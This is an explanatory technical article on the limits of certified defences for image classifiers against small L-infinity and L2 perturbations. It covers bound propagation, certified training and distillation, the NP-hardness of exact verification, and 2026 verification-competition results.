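# Limits of certified defences that cover only small L-infinity and L2 perturbations

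## What a certificate promises and why it is stated for a small ball

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a class, such as "horse" or "truck". Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures but can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are pictures deliberately altered so that the classifier gets them wrong although their true class has not changed. A certified defence provides a proof that, for a given input, no alteration within a stated set can change the classifier's answer. Researchers have mostly chosen a very small set, and much of what certified defences can and cannot do follows from that choice.

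The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which raised or lowered every number in a photograph of a panda by 0.007. On the scale used by GoogLeNet, the network under attack, that is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet's output changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the labels in a later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The attack used the gradient to compute whether raising each number would raise or lower the network's error, then moved the number in the direction that increased the error.

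Such tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across many input values. Suppose a classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves each value by ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with n even though each value still moves by only ε. A typical input from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums to be vulnerable in the same way.

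### The certified property

The perturbation set is the set of altered versions of an input against which a defence claims to hold. Writing one down requires a measure of how large a change is. If δ is the list of changes to the n values, the two usual measures are:

- the L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, which is the largest single change;
- the L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), which is ordinary straight-line distance.

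All inputs within distance ε of an input x, in a chosen norm, form a norm ball around x. If an input had only two values, the L-infinity ball would be a square and the L2 ball a disc. Write f(x) for the class that the classifier predicts. The certified property, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a recent tutorial, state it for a general distance, is then

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

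The guarantee is hard to prove because it must hold for every image in the ball. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images, have 3,072 values each. If an attacker may move each value up or down by as many as 8 of its 256 levels, each value has up to 17 possible settings, and the ball contains up to 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Nobody can test them one by one, so the guarantee has to come from reasoning about the whole set at once.

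For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, the distance from x to the nearest input with the other answer has a simple formula. In the L2 norm it is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. In the L-infinity norm the divisor is instead the sum of the absolute weights, which is the m·n of the attack above, so a classifier that spreads its decision over very many inputs has a small L-infinity radius unless its scores are also large. Deep networks have no such formula, so a verifier (a program that tries to prove the property) has to compute bounds. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, describes this task as finding the minimum lead that the true class has over any other class anywhere in the ball. The property holds if that minimum is above zero.

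The certified radius is the distance from an input x within which a proof guarantees that the network's answer stays the same. It may be much shorter than the distance at which the answer first changes, so a small certified radius can mean either that the network is fragile or that the proof is crude.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for an input that is robust. Most practical methods have this limitation because complete verification of common networks is NP-complete and gets very slow as the networks grow.

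Proofs of soundness also assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the radius a method would yield in real-number arithmetic from the radius its implementation computes, which may not be sound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions of the annual competition allowed a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. They removed the tolerance on inputs for the latest edition, but acknowledge that results very close to the boundary can still change with the details of the computation.

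Certificates also differ in whether their proof involves chance. A deterministic certificate is never wrong, apart from rounding errors. A probabilistic certificate relies on random sampling, so the procedure has a small probability α of issuing a false certificate, which the user sets beforehand at, say, 0.1%. α does not measure the share of attacks that succeed, because if the certificate is correct, every attack inside the ball fails.

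Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share that it gets right and for which the verifier also proves robustness at ε. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports an ImageNet classifier with a standard accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at L2 radius 0.5. The classifier gets another 18% of images right without a proof of robustness at that radius, and these figures do not show how many of them an attacker could flip.

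### Proof against survival

Most defences against adversarial examples come with no proof of robustness. The most successful of them, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images. Its developers then attack the trained network and report how often it still gives the right answer. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adversarially trained network reached 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, with changes of up to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm.

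The share of images that are truly robust lies between a lower limit, certified accuracy, which a better proof can only raise, and an upper limit, the share that survives known attacks, which a better attack can only lower. The upper limit has been unreliable. Cohen and colleagues point to a series of papers in which stronger attacks broke defences that had initially looked robust. Still, the lack of a certificate is not evidence of weakness, because a network may be very hard to fool even if nobody has a practical way to prove it.

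### Why the ball is small

A proof that a classifier's prediction stays constant is desirable only where the true class is constant too, which is plausible only for changes one can barely see. Small balls are the standard choice for this reason and because they are mathematically convenient, but only the first reason requires a small radius by itself.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the cleanest version of the argument that small changes leave the true class unchanged. If a change is too small for the camera or the file format to record, no sensible classifier should change its output. The argument weakens for larger changes, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show how it fails in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took a classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a certified accuracy of 87% at L-infinity radius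 0.4, on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then altered images by hand within that radius to turn the digits into other digits. People no longer gave the original label to 88% of the altered images, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep labelling a 3 as "3" throughout a ball that also contained legible 5s.

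Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of distance, so that the large radius can be kept, is as hard as solving the original classification task. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, it would give a perfect classifier, which would label each image by looking up the nearest labelled example.

The distances between images of different classes give an estimate of how large the balls can be. If two such images are a distance d apart, balls of radius larger than d/2 around them overlap, and no classifier can be both correct and robust on both images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair with different labels is 0.212 apart in the L-infinity norm, so balls do not overlap up to a radius of 0.106,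 more than three times the usual 0.031. For MNIST, the closest pair is 0.737 apart, so overlap starts at a radius of about 0.37, which is below the 0.4 of the broken certificate.

Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy are compatible at the usual radii. That seems right for the images in the data sets, but an attacker can create new images in the gaps between them. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits within radius 0.3, at which no two training images of different classes collide. Their changes still altered the human label in 21% of cases when made with an automated method and 26% when made by hand.

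Even the usual CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, may be close to the size at which perturbations change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong and judged that 727 of them, about 7% of the whole test set, no longer fitted their label. Some showed no clear object, and others showed an object of the wrong class. The study is small (the raters were three members of the team plus GPT-4), and the images came from attacks on an unusually robust network, which tend to produce more meaningful changes. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that 8/255 is needlessly small.

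The ball is convenient for computation. An L-infinity ball gives each input value its own interval, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and a verifier can compute how these intervals change layer by layer through a network. Much of certified training works this way. An L2 ball is the same in every direction, and so is Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues use this match in randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. They prove that if only the vote shares are known, the provable set is exactly an L2 ball. Another method, described by Brau and colleagues, needs just one number, a limit L on how fast the network's scores can change per unit of L2 distance. The certified radius is then the top class's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2·L. Each of these calculations relies on the set having a simple shape and a single size, and the set of all photographs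 of the same panda has neither.

### How far the usual radii reach

The same radius allows very different perturbations in the L-infinity and L2 norms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. The corners of the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) are therefore far outside an L2 ball of radius 0.5 or 1.

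In an ImageNet photograph, an L2 perturbation of size 0.5 spread evenly over all 150,528 values changes each by 0.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0013, a third of one grey level. A perturbation of the same size concentrated in a single value changes it by 127 levels. Cohen and colleagues give comparable figures for radius 1.0, which allows one pixel to change by 255 levels, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each.

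A certificate in one norm guarantees little in the other. The largest L-infinity ball that fits inside the ImageNet ball of L2 radius 0.5 has a radius of about a third of a grey level. An 8-bit file cannot store a change that small, so the ball contains no altered 8-bit image. Conversely, an L-infinity certificate at 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, because an attacker can put the entire L2 change into one value.

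### One input at a time

A certificate applies to one network, one input and one radius. In the verification competition, a robustness problem likewise specifies a classifier, a single image, a value of ε and a time limit. A certified accuracy of 49% means that proofs succeeded on 49% of the images in a test set. The procedure has to be run again for each new image, and it may well fail.

A certificate does not guarantee that the answer is correct. A classifier that returned "truck" for every picture would earn a certificate of any radius on all of them. Certified accuracy screens out wrong answers by comparing them with the known labels of a test set, but a deployed system has no such labels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that an adversarial example can itself lie well inside the region of the wrong class and receive a certificate there. The system's operator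 sees only the picture that arrives, which may have been altered. The certificate establishes that if the picture is an altered version of an original at most ε away, the classifier would have given that original the same answer.

The certificate's practical value therefore depends on whether attackers stay within ε. That is a natural assumption when an altered image must look untouched to a person, though even then the norms only loosely match what people notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which people hardly notice but which is a large change in any such norm for most images. The assumption is weaker for other kinds of input. The author of a malicious program can rewrite its file without changing what the program does, and has no need to keep the new bytes close to the old ones.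 A proof about a small ball does not show how well the defence would work against such an attacker.

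## Training image classifiers whose robustness can be proved

Verifiers can prove very little about a network trained in the ordinary way. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reports that even among images on which attacks fail, only a small percentage can be verified. Researchers therefore train networks so that a verifier can bound their scores, which requires a bounding method fast enough to run at every training step.

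### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation carries the input intervals of the L-infinity ball through the network, giving every neuron its own interval. A typical layer first forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values h, z = Wh + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. It then applies the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

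If the incoming intervals have midpoints c and half-widths r, the intervals for the weighted sums have

midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. A negative weight turns an interval around but does not make it narrower, so every weight adds to the width. Each sum now has a lower end l and an upper end u. The ReLU never decreases, so its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and these are the intervals that enter the next layer.

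At the last layer, the verifier subtracts the highest possible score of each other class from the lowest possible score of the true class. The proof succeeds if every difference is positive. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It is sound but incomplete, because the intervals may include combinations of values that no image produces.

### Linear relaxation

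Linear relaxation encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers, and so retains some information about how the neuron depends on the input. For a ReLU with output h whose input z lies in [l, u], there are three cases:

- if l ≥ 0, the output is exactly z;
- if u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0;
- if l < 0 < u, the ReLU bends inside the interval, and the two lines are
  - upper line: h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),
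  - lower line: h ≥ s·z, for any slope s between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the points on the ReLU's graph at the two ends of the interval, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with a slope that the verifier can set.

To find a lower bound on an output, the verifier works backwards from it. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with that neuron's lower line, and each one that has a negative weight with its upper line, until only a weighted sum of the input values remains. The minimum of this sum over the ball is its value at x minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, just as for a linear classifier.

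Cullen and colleagues note that linear relaxation usually gives tighter bounds than intervals, but intervals apply more generally. The bound from a linear relaxation also depends on the slopes it uses. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the bound as high as possible, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues.

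### A network that never changes its answer

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how far such bounds can fall short. Let

z = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(z), y = 1 + h₁ − h₂.

The two neurons are identical, so they cancel and the output y is 1 for every input. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y > 0 in an L-infinity ball around (1, 1). The property is true at every radius.

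**Intervals.** Each input lies in [1 − ε, 1 + ε], so z lies in [2 − 2ε, 2 + 2ε]. As long as ε is at most 1, z cannot be negative, and h₁ and h₂ have this same interval. The lowest output that the intervals allow is

1 + (2 − 2ε) − (2 + 2ε) = 1 − 4ε,

which is above zero only for ε below 0.25. This bound pairs the smallest value of h₁ with the largest value of h₂, although the two are always equal. No ReLU bends at these radii, so the entire error comes from treating h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary separately. Beyond ε = 1 the neurons' interval is [0, 2 + 2ε], and the bound becomes 1 − (2 + 2ε) = −1 − 2ε.

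**Linear relaxation.** Up to ε = 1 both neurons equal z exactly, so the substitution gives y = 1 + z − z = 1 and there is no error at all. For larger ε, l = 2 − 2ε is negative, u = 2 + 2ε, and u − l = 4ε. Replacing h₁ with its lower line and h₂ with its upper line gives

y ≥ 1 + s·z − (1 + ε)(z − 2 + 2ε)/(2ε).

The right-hand side is a straight line in z, so its minimum lies at one end of the interval:

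- at z = l it equals 1 − s(2ε − 2);
- at z = u it equals 1 − (1 − s)(2 + 2ε).

A larger s lowers the value at l and raises the value at u. The best choice makes them equal, which happens at s = (1 + ε)/(2ε), where the lower line is parallel to the upper one. The bound is then

1 − (ε² − 1)/ε = 1 − ε + 1/ε.

The bound is positive as long as ε² − ε − 1 < 0, which holds for ε below (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.62. With the slope fixed at s = 1, the bound would be 3 − 2ε, so the proof would fail at ε = 1.5.

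If z ≥ 0, both neurons equal z, so y = 1 + z − z = 1. If z < 0, both neurons are 0, so y = 1. These cases cover every input, so this proof by case split works for every ε.

| ε | True minimum of y | Interval bound | Best linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −4 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | −5 | −0.5 |

The bounds get looser as ε grows. The interval bound is too low by 4ε up to ε = 1, and the linear bound is too low by ε − 1/ε beyond that. The effect compounds in a deep network, because a larger ball makes more neurons' activation functions bend within their input intervals, and the error from each layer widens the intervals that enter the next.

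### Training on the worst case

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the true label. Write L(x′) for the loss on an altered image x′, scored against the label of the original x. A network meant to be robust should have a low worst-case loss,

L*(x) = max L(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, so training has to use a substitute. Adversarial training runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves back into the ball whenever it has left it. The loss on the resulting image, L_attack, can only be at or below the true maximum. Certified training instead computes the loss from the worst score differences that the bounds allow. This loss, L_bound, can only be at or above the maximum:

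L_attack ≤ L* ≤ L_bound.

Lowering L_bound reduces the damage that a real attack could do and moves the weights towards values for which the bounds are tight. In the toy network, multiplying the output weights of h₁ and h₂ by 0.1 would leave y at 1 for every input but raise the interval bound from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 0.4ε. Training on intervals favours such changes, which make a network's robustness easier to prove.

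Training with the interval loss also makes a network less accurate, because it shrinks some of the weights that help it classify images. The network may need the difference between two related neurons to tell a horse from a deer, but the loss penalises that difference as though the neurons could vary independently.

Networks trained on linear relaxations have consistently performed worse than networks trained on intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds and so should sacrifice less accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two earlier findings that may explain this. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Mao and colleagues found that training on intervals makes a network's intervals tighter, which they did not see with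 other methods. Looser bounds can therefore be better for training, and tighter ones can still be used for the final proof.

The first certified-training methods minimised more or less only L_bound. Wong and Kolter did so in 2018 with a linear relaxation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trace interval training to Gowal and colleagues in 2019. Gowal and colleagues had to increase ε slowly over hundreds of passes through the training data to keep training stable. In 2021 Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule with better starting weights and an extra penalty term. Their network reached 48.94% standard accuracy and 34.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

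### Mixing attacks with intervals

Newer methods use both sides of the inequality. SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, first finds an attacked image and then computes intervals only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP, published by De Palma and colleagues in 2024, is simpler and adds the two losses with a weight w between 0 and 1:

L = w·L_bound + (1 − w)·L_attack.

At w = 0 this is adversarial training, and at w = 1 it is pure interval training. In between, the mixed loss may be above or below the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove robustness. The guarantee comes from running a sound verifier on the finished network, and it holds regardless of how the network was trained.

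*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls losses that can move continuously between the two ends "expressive", and attributes the best recent results to this property. Melis and colleagues tested the effect of the weight w with their own mixed loss on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. As they reduced w, standard accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, which suggests that pure interval training restricts the network more than the proof requires.

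For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues report on six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Three use CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network usually tested in this field, and three use a wider version. The certified accuracies come from running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network.

| Data set and L-infinity radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
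| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. On unaltered images, the CNN-7 trained for radius 2/255 is about 12 percentage points less accurate than that, and the one trained for 8/255 is about 38 points less accurate. The 8/255 network's certified accuracy of 35.49% is well above the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every image the same label, but nearly two thirds of the test images have no answer that is both correct and proven robust. The wider network's certified accuracy at 2/255 is low partly because some proofs ran out of time.

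### Learning from a teacher that cannot be certified

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, and two methods from 2026 aim to transfer some of that accuracy to certified networks through distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In both methods, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student.

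De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the student network's features, which are the values that enter its last layer, with the teacher's. The ideal penalty would be the largest value of ‖h(x′) − h_T(x)‖₂² over the ball, where h(x′) are the student's features on an altered image and h_T(x) are the teacher's on the original. Like the worst-case loss, this maximum is too hard to compute. De Palma instead trains on a mixture of a lower bound, computed at an attacked image, and an upper bound, computed from intervals, alongside a loss closely related to MTL-IBP.

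AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, leaves the interval part of MTL-IBP alone and changes only the attack part. The student receives an attacked image and has to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives for the unaltered one:

L = w·L_bound + (1 − w)·KL(teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With an ordinary label such as "horse", the loss keeps falling however far the horse score rises above the others. A teacher that gives 80% to "horse" and 10% to "deer" sets a finite target, because the student matches that ratio when its horse score is ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.1 above its deer score. Melis and colleagues argue that this makes the loss smoother. It may also reduce the need for large weights, which widen intervals, though they did not test that explanation separately.

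Part of the recent progress came from better tuning of older methods. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically over the training settings of several methods, with 300 trials for each method and test. The table below gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. For each re-tuned method, it uses the setting with the highest certified accuracy of those Kaulen and colleagues list. The figures for CC-Dist and SortNet are published results that Melis and colleagues collected.

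| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only, re-tuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 69.18 / 55.99% | 50.98 / 35.35% | 32.12 / 21.60% |
| SABR, re-tuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 80.15 / 64.44% | 54.93 / 34.96% | 40.61 / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, re-tuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.87 / 64.54% | 54.18 / 35.27% | 39.75 / 30.67% |
| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.55 / 64.60% | 55.13 / 35.52% | 43.78 / 27.88% |
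| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21 / 65.08% | 53.69 / 35.84% | 40.06 / 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94% | 54.84 / 40.39% | 25.69 / 18.18% |

No method has the highest certified accuracy on all three tests. The competition's CNN-7 leads at 2/255 (66.04%), and the re-tuned MTL-IBP leads on TinyImageNet. SortNet leads at 8/255 but does much worse on the other two tests. It is an older, specialised design whose scores cannot change by more than the largest change to any input value.

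Differences of a point or less deserve little weight. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using the test images, which they say is common practice in the field and clearly a problem. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with images held back from the training set, the results were almost always worse. The comparison between the two distillation methods also depends on the set-up. Melis and colleagues ran both in the same software with the same teacher, and AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 5.4 points higher. But they ran CC-Dist with the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and AD-CERT beats CC-Dist's published result by only half a point.

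The difference in progress between the two CIFAR-10 radii is much larger than these uncertainties. At 2/255, certified accuracy has risen by about ten points over well-tuned interval training. At 8/255, the best method for ReLU networks is only half a point better than interval training and less than one point better than the 2021 result. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. This would be expected if looseness grows with ε, since a network then has to lose more of its useful structure to keep the intervals narrow.

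A stronger verifier would not help much with these networks. At 8/255, AD-CERT's student classifies 36.69% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, and the verifier proves 35.84% robust, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points. The gap is 3.3 points at 2/255 and about 3 points on TinyImageNet. Most of the accuracy loss happens in training. At 8/255, the teacher has a standard accuracy of 73.55%, compared with the student's 53.69%, and classifies 41.99% of images correctly under AutoAttack.

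The student gains provable robustness. Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero, but they base this on only ten images per teacher, and the verifier could not prove robustness on any of them within 1,000 seconds. The student's loss of standard accuracy depends heavily on the task. On MNIST at radius 0.1, its standard accuracy is only 0.22 percentage points below its teacher's.

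### What intervals cannot prove

Some of this difficulty comes from interval arithmetic itself. Mirman and colleagues consider points on a line, spaced 2 apart, with alternating positive and negative labels, so a classifier could be robust around each point at every radius below 1. They prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can always achieve this. But with as few as three points, there is no ReLU network of any size or shape for which interval arithmetic can prove robustness around every point at all of these radii, even if the network is in fact robust there.

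Their result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger and covers smaller radii. Intervals cannot prove any such network, however many neurons it has, robust at radius α around ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This rules out a proof for nine or more points at radius 0.5, half of the possible maximum, and for 25 or more at radius 0.1.

Intervals fail here for the same reason as in the toy network. To change sign repeatedly, the network's output has to keep turning, and each turn needs neurons with new slopes. Upward and downward slopes largely cancel in the output itself, but the interval calculation adds up their sizes. With enough points, the total at one end of the row is so large that the interval there contains both signs.

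These theorems do not establish the cause of the gap between certified and standard accuracy, although Mirman and colleagues present them as an explanation for it. The three-point result concerns radii arbitrarily close to half the distance between points of different classes. The usual CIFAR-10 radius is less than a third of that half-distance, according to measurements by Yang and colleagues. The stronger result covers small radii, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, and CNN-7 has more.

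Deeper networks can in principle do much better. Earlier work cited by Mirman and colleagues proves that networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function closely while interval arithmetic still gives nearly exact bounds on their outputs. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends this to networks that compute with rounded numbers, as real computers do. So for any fixed radius below the half-distance, there is a network that interval arithmetic can certify on all the points. These proofs do not show that such a network would be of practical size, that training would find it, or that it would classify new images well.

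The impossibility theorems also apply only to proofs that use intervals alone. The networks in the tables above were trained with intervals, but α,β-CROWN verified the competition models with linear relaxation and case splits. A case split also removed the error in the toy network. Two cases were enough there because the two neurons were identical, but a network with thousands of neurons that bend independently can need far more.

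## Exact verification and its running time

A complete verifier always reaches an answer eventually by splitting the problem into cases, as in the toy network. Its running time depends on how many cases it examines, and for ReLU networks that number can double with each additional neuron. A result from theoretical computer science suggests that no method can avoid such growth on all networks.

### A logic formula written as a network

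The result relies on 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each made of three true-or-false variables, any of which may be negated. The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Checking a proposed choice is easy, but every known method for finding one that works takes exponentially long on the hardest formulas, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for 3-SAT.

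Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard because any 3-SAT formula can be written as a network. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, part of the 2026 verification competition, writes formulas as networks with a single hidden layer. According to Ladner and colleagues, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs. The weights below fit that design, with each input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

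Every clause gets one neuron. In "a or not b or c", the number of true parts is a + (1 − b) + c, and the neuron computes

ReLU(1 − [a + (1 − b) + c]) = ReLU(b − a − c).

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the clause's neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) and 0 otherwise. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all clause neurons, so it equals 1 exactly when every clause is true.

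The clause neurons alone are not enough, because the network also accepts fractions. Setting every input to 0.5 makes the sum in each clause 1.5, so y₁ is 1 even for a contradictory formula. The other 2v neurons exclude fractions. For each input xᵢ, two of them form

ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1),

which is 0 at xᵢ = 0 and xᵢ = 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, adds these up. The formula can be satisfied exactly if some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

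This problem can be stated as a question about robustness in an L-infinity ball. A classifier that outputs "yes" if y₁ − y₂ ≥ 1 and "no" otherwise outputs "yes" only where y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, because y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0. The allowed inputs form the ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, …, 0.5), and the classifier outputs "no" at that centre. It is therefore robust on the ball if and only if the formula has no solution.

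NP-hardness is about the worst case, and many individual problems are easy. The benchmark contains 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. Four of the competition's 13 tools solved all 100, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

### Branch and bound

The best complete verifiers use branch and bound, which alternates between computing bounds and splitting cases:

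1. Compute a lower bound on the true class's lead over the other classes, for instance with linear relaxation. If it is above zero, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, pick an undecided neuron, meaning one whose input z can be either negative or positive within the ball.
3. Split the problem into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. Neither contains the bend, so that neuron no longer adds any relaxation error.
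4. Compute new bounds for both cases, discard every case in which the bound is above zero, and go on splitting the others.

The property is proved when no cases are left. An attack usually runs first, because a single counterexample ends the search. The method is complete because, in a case with no undecided neurons, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs under linear constraints, and standard optimisation finds its exact minimum.

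With k undecided neurons there are up to 2ᵏ cases. For k = 50 that is about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years to check at a million cases per second. Real searches are usually far shorter, because the verifier can discard a case long before it has decided every neuron, and one split often decides other neurons too, as it did in the toy network.

The search takes a long time when the lead is small, because the bounds must then be nearly exact before they rise above zero. It also takes a long time when the network's neurons depend on each other in ways that the relaxation ignores. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds such networks on purpose. One design uses pairs of neurons that receive s + b and s + c, and subtracts the second output from the first. Because b is larger than c, the difference is never negative.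 But if s ranges from −1 to 1, with b = 0.1 and c = 0, bounding the two neurons separately gives a difference as low as −1. A network can contain many such pairs, each with its own s, and splitting one pair may do little to tighten the bounds on the others.

A larger ε leaves more neurons undecided. A first-layer neuron bends where its input w·x + b is zero. The distance from x to the nearest such point follows from the formula for linear classifiers, so the neuron is undecided as soon as

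ε > |w·x + b| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

As the ball grows, it reaches more of these points. The intervals entering deeper layers also widen, which leaves more neurons undecided there. If a larger ε doubles k, it squares the worst-case number of cases.

A verifier can also split the range of an input value instead of a neuron. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input collision-avoidance networks of the ACAS Xu benchmark. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so halving each value's range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

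### What 60,000 queries cost

The six certified networks described in the previous section are a good measure of running time because their developers trained them to be easy to verify. Their certified accuracies come from 60,000 queries that Konstantin Kaulen ran with α,β-CROWN, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of these, 2,994 timed out without a result. Those timeouts alone used about 832 machine-hours, or nearly five weeks on one machine.

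Excluding the images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered raises the share of timeouts, because those images are already counterexamples and need no search. The last column of the table divides the timeouts reported by Ladner and colleagues by the number of images each network classifies correctly.

| Data set and radius | Network | Timeouts | Share of 10,000 queries | Share of correctly classified images |
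|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 658 | 6.58% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 1,433 | 14.33% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 134 | 1.34% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 132 | 1.32% | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 236 | 2.36% | 5.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 401 | 4.01% | 9.6% |

So many images time out at 2/255 that it is unclear which CIFAR-10 network is more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the standard network's certified accuracy would rise from 66.04% to 72.62% and the wide network's from 60.28% to 74.61%, which would put the wide network ahead. Kaulen concludes that better training has limited practical value if the resulting guarantees take too much computation to establish.

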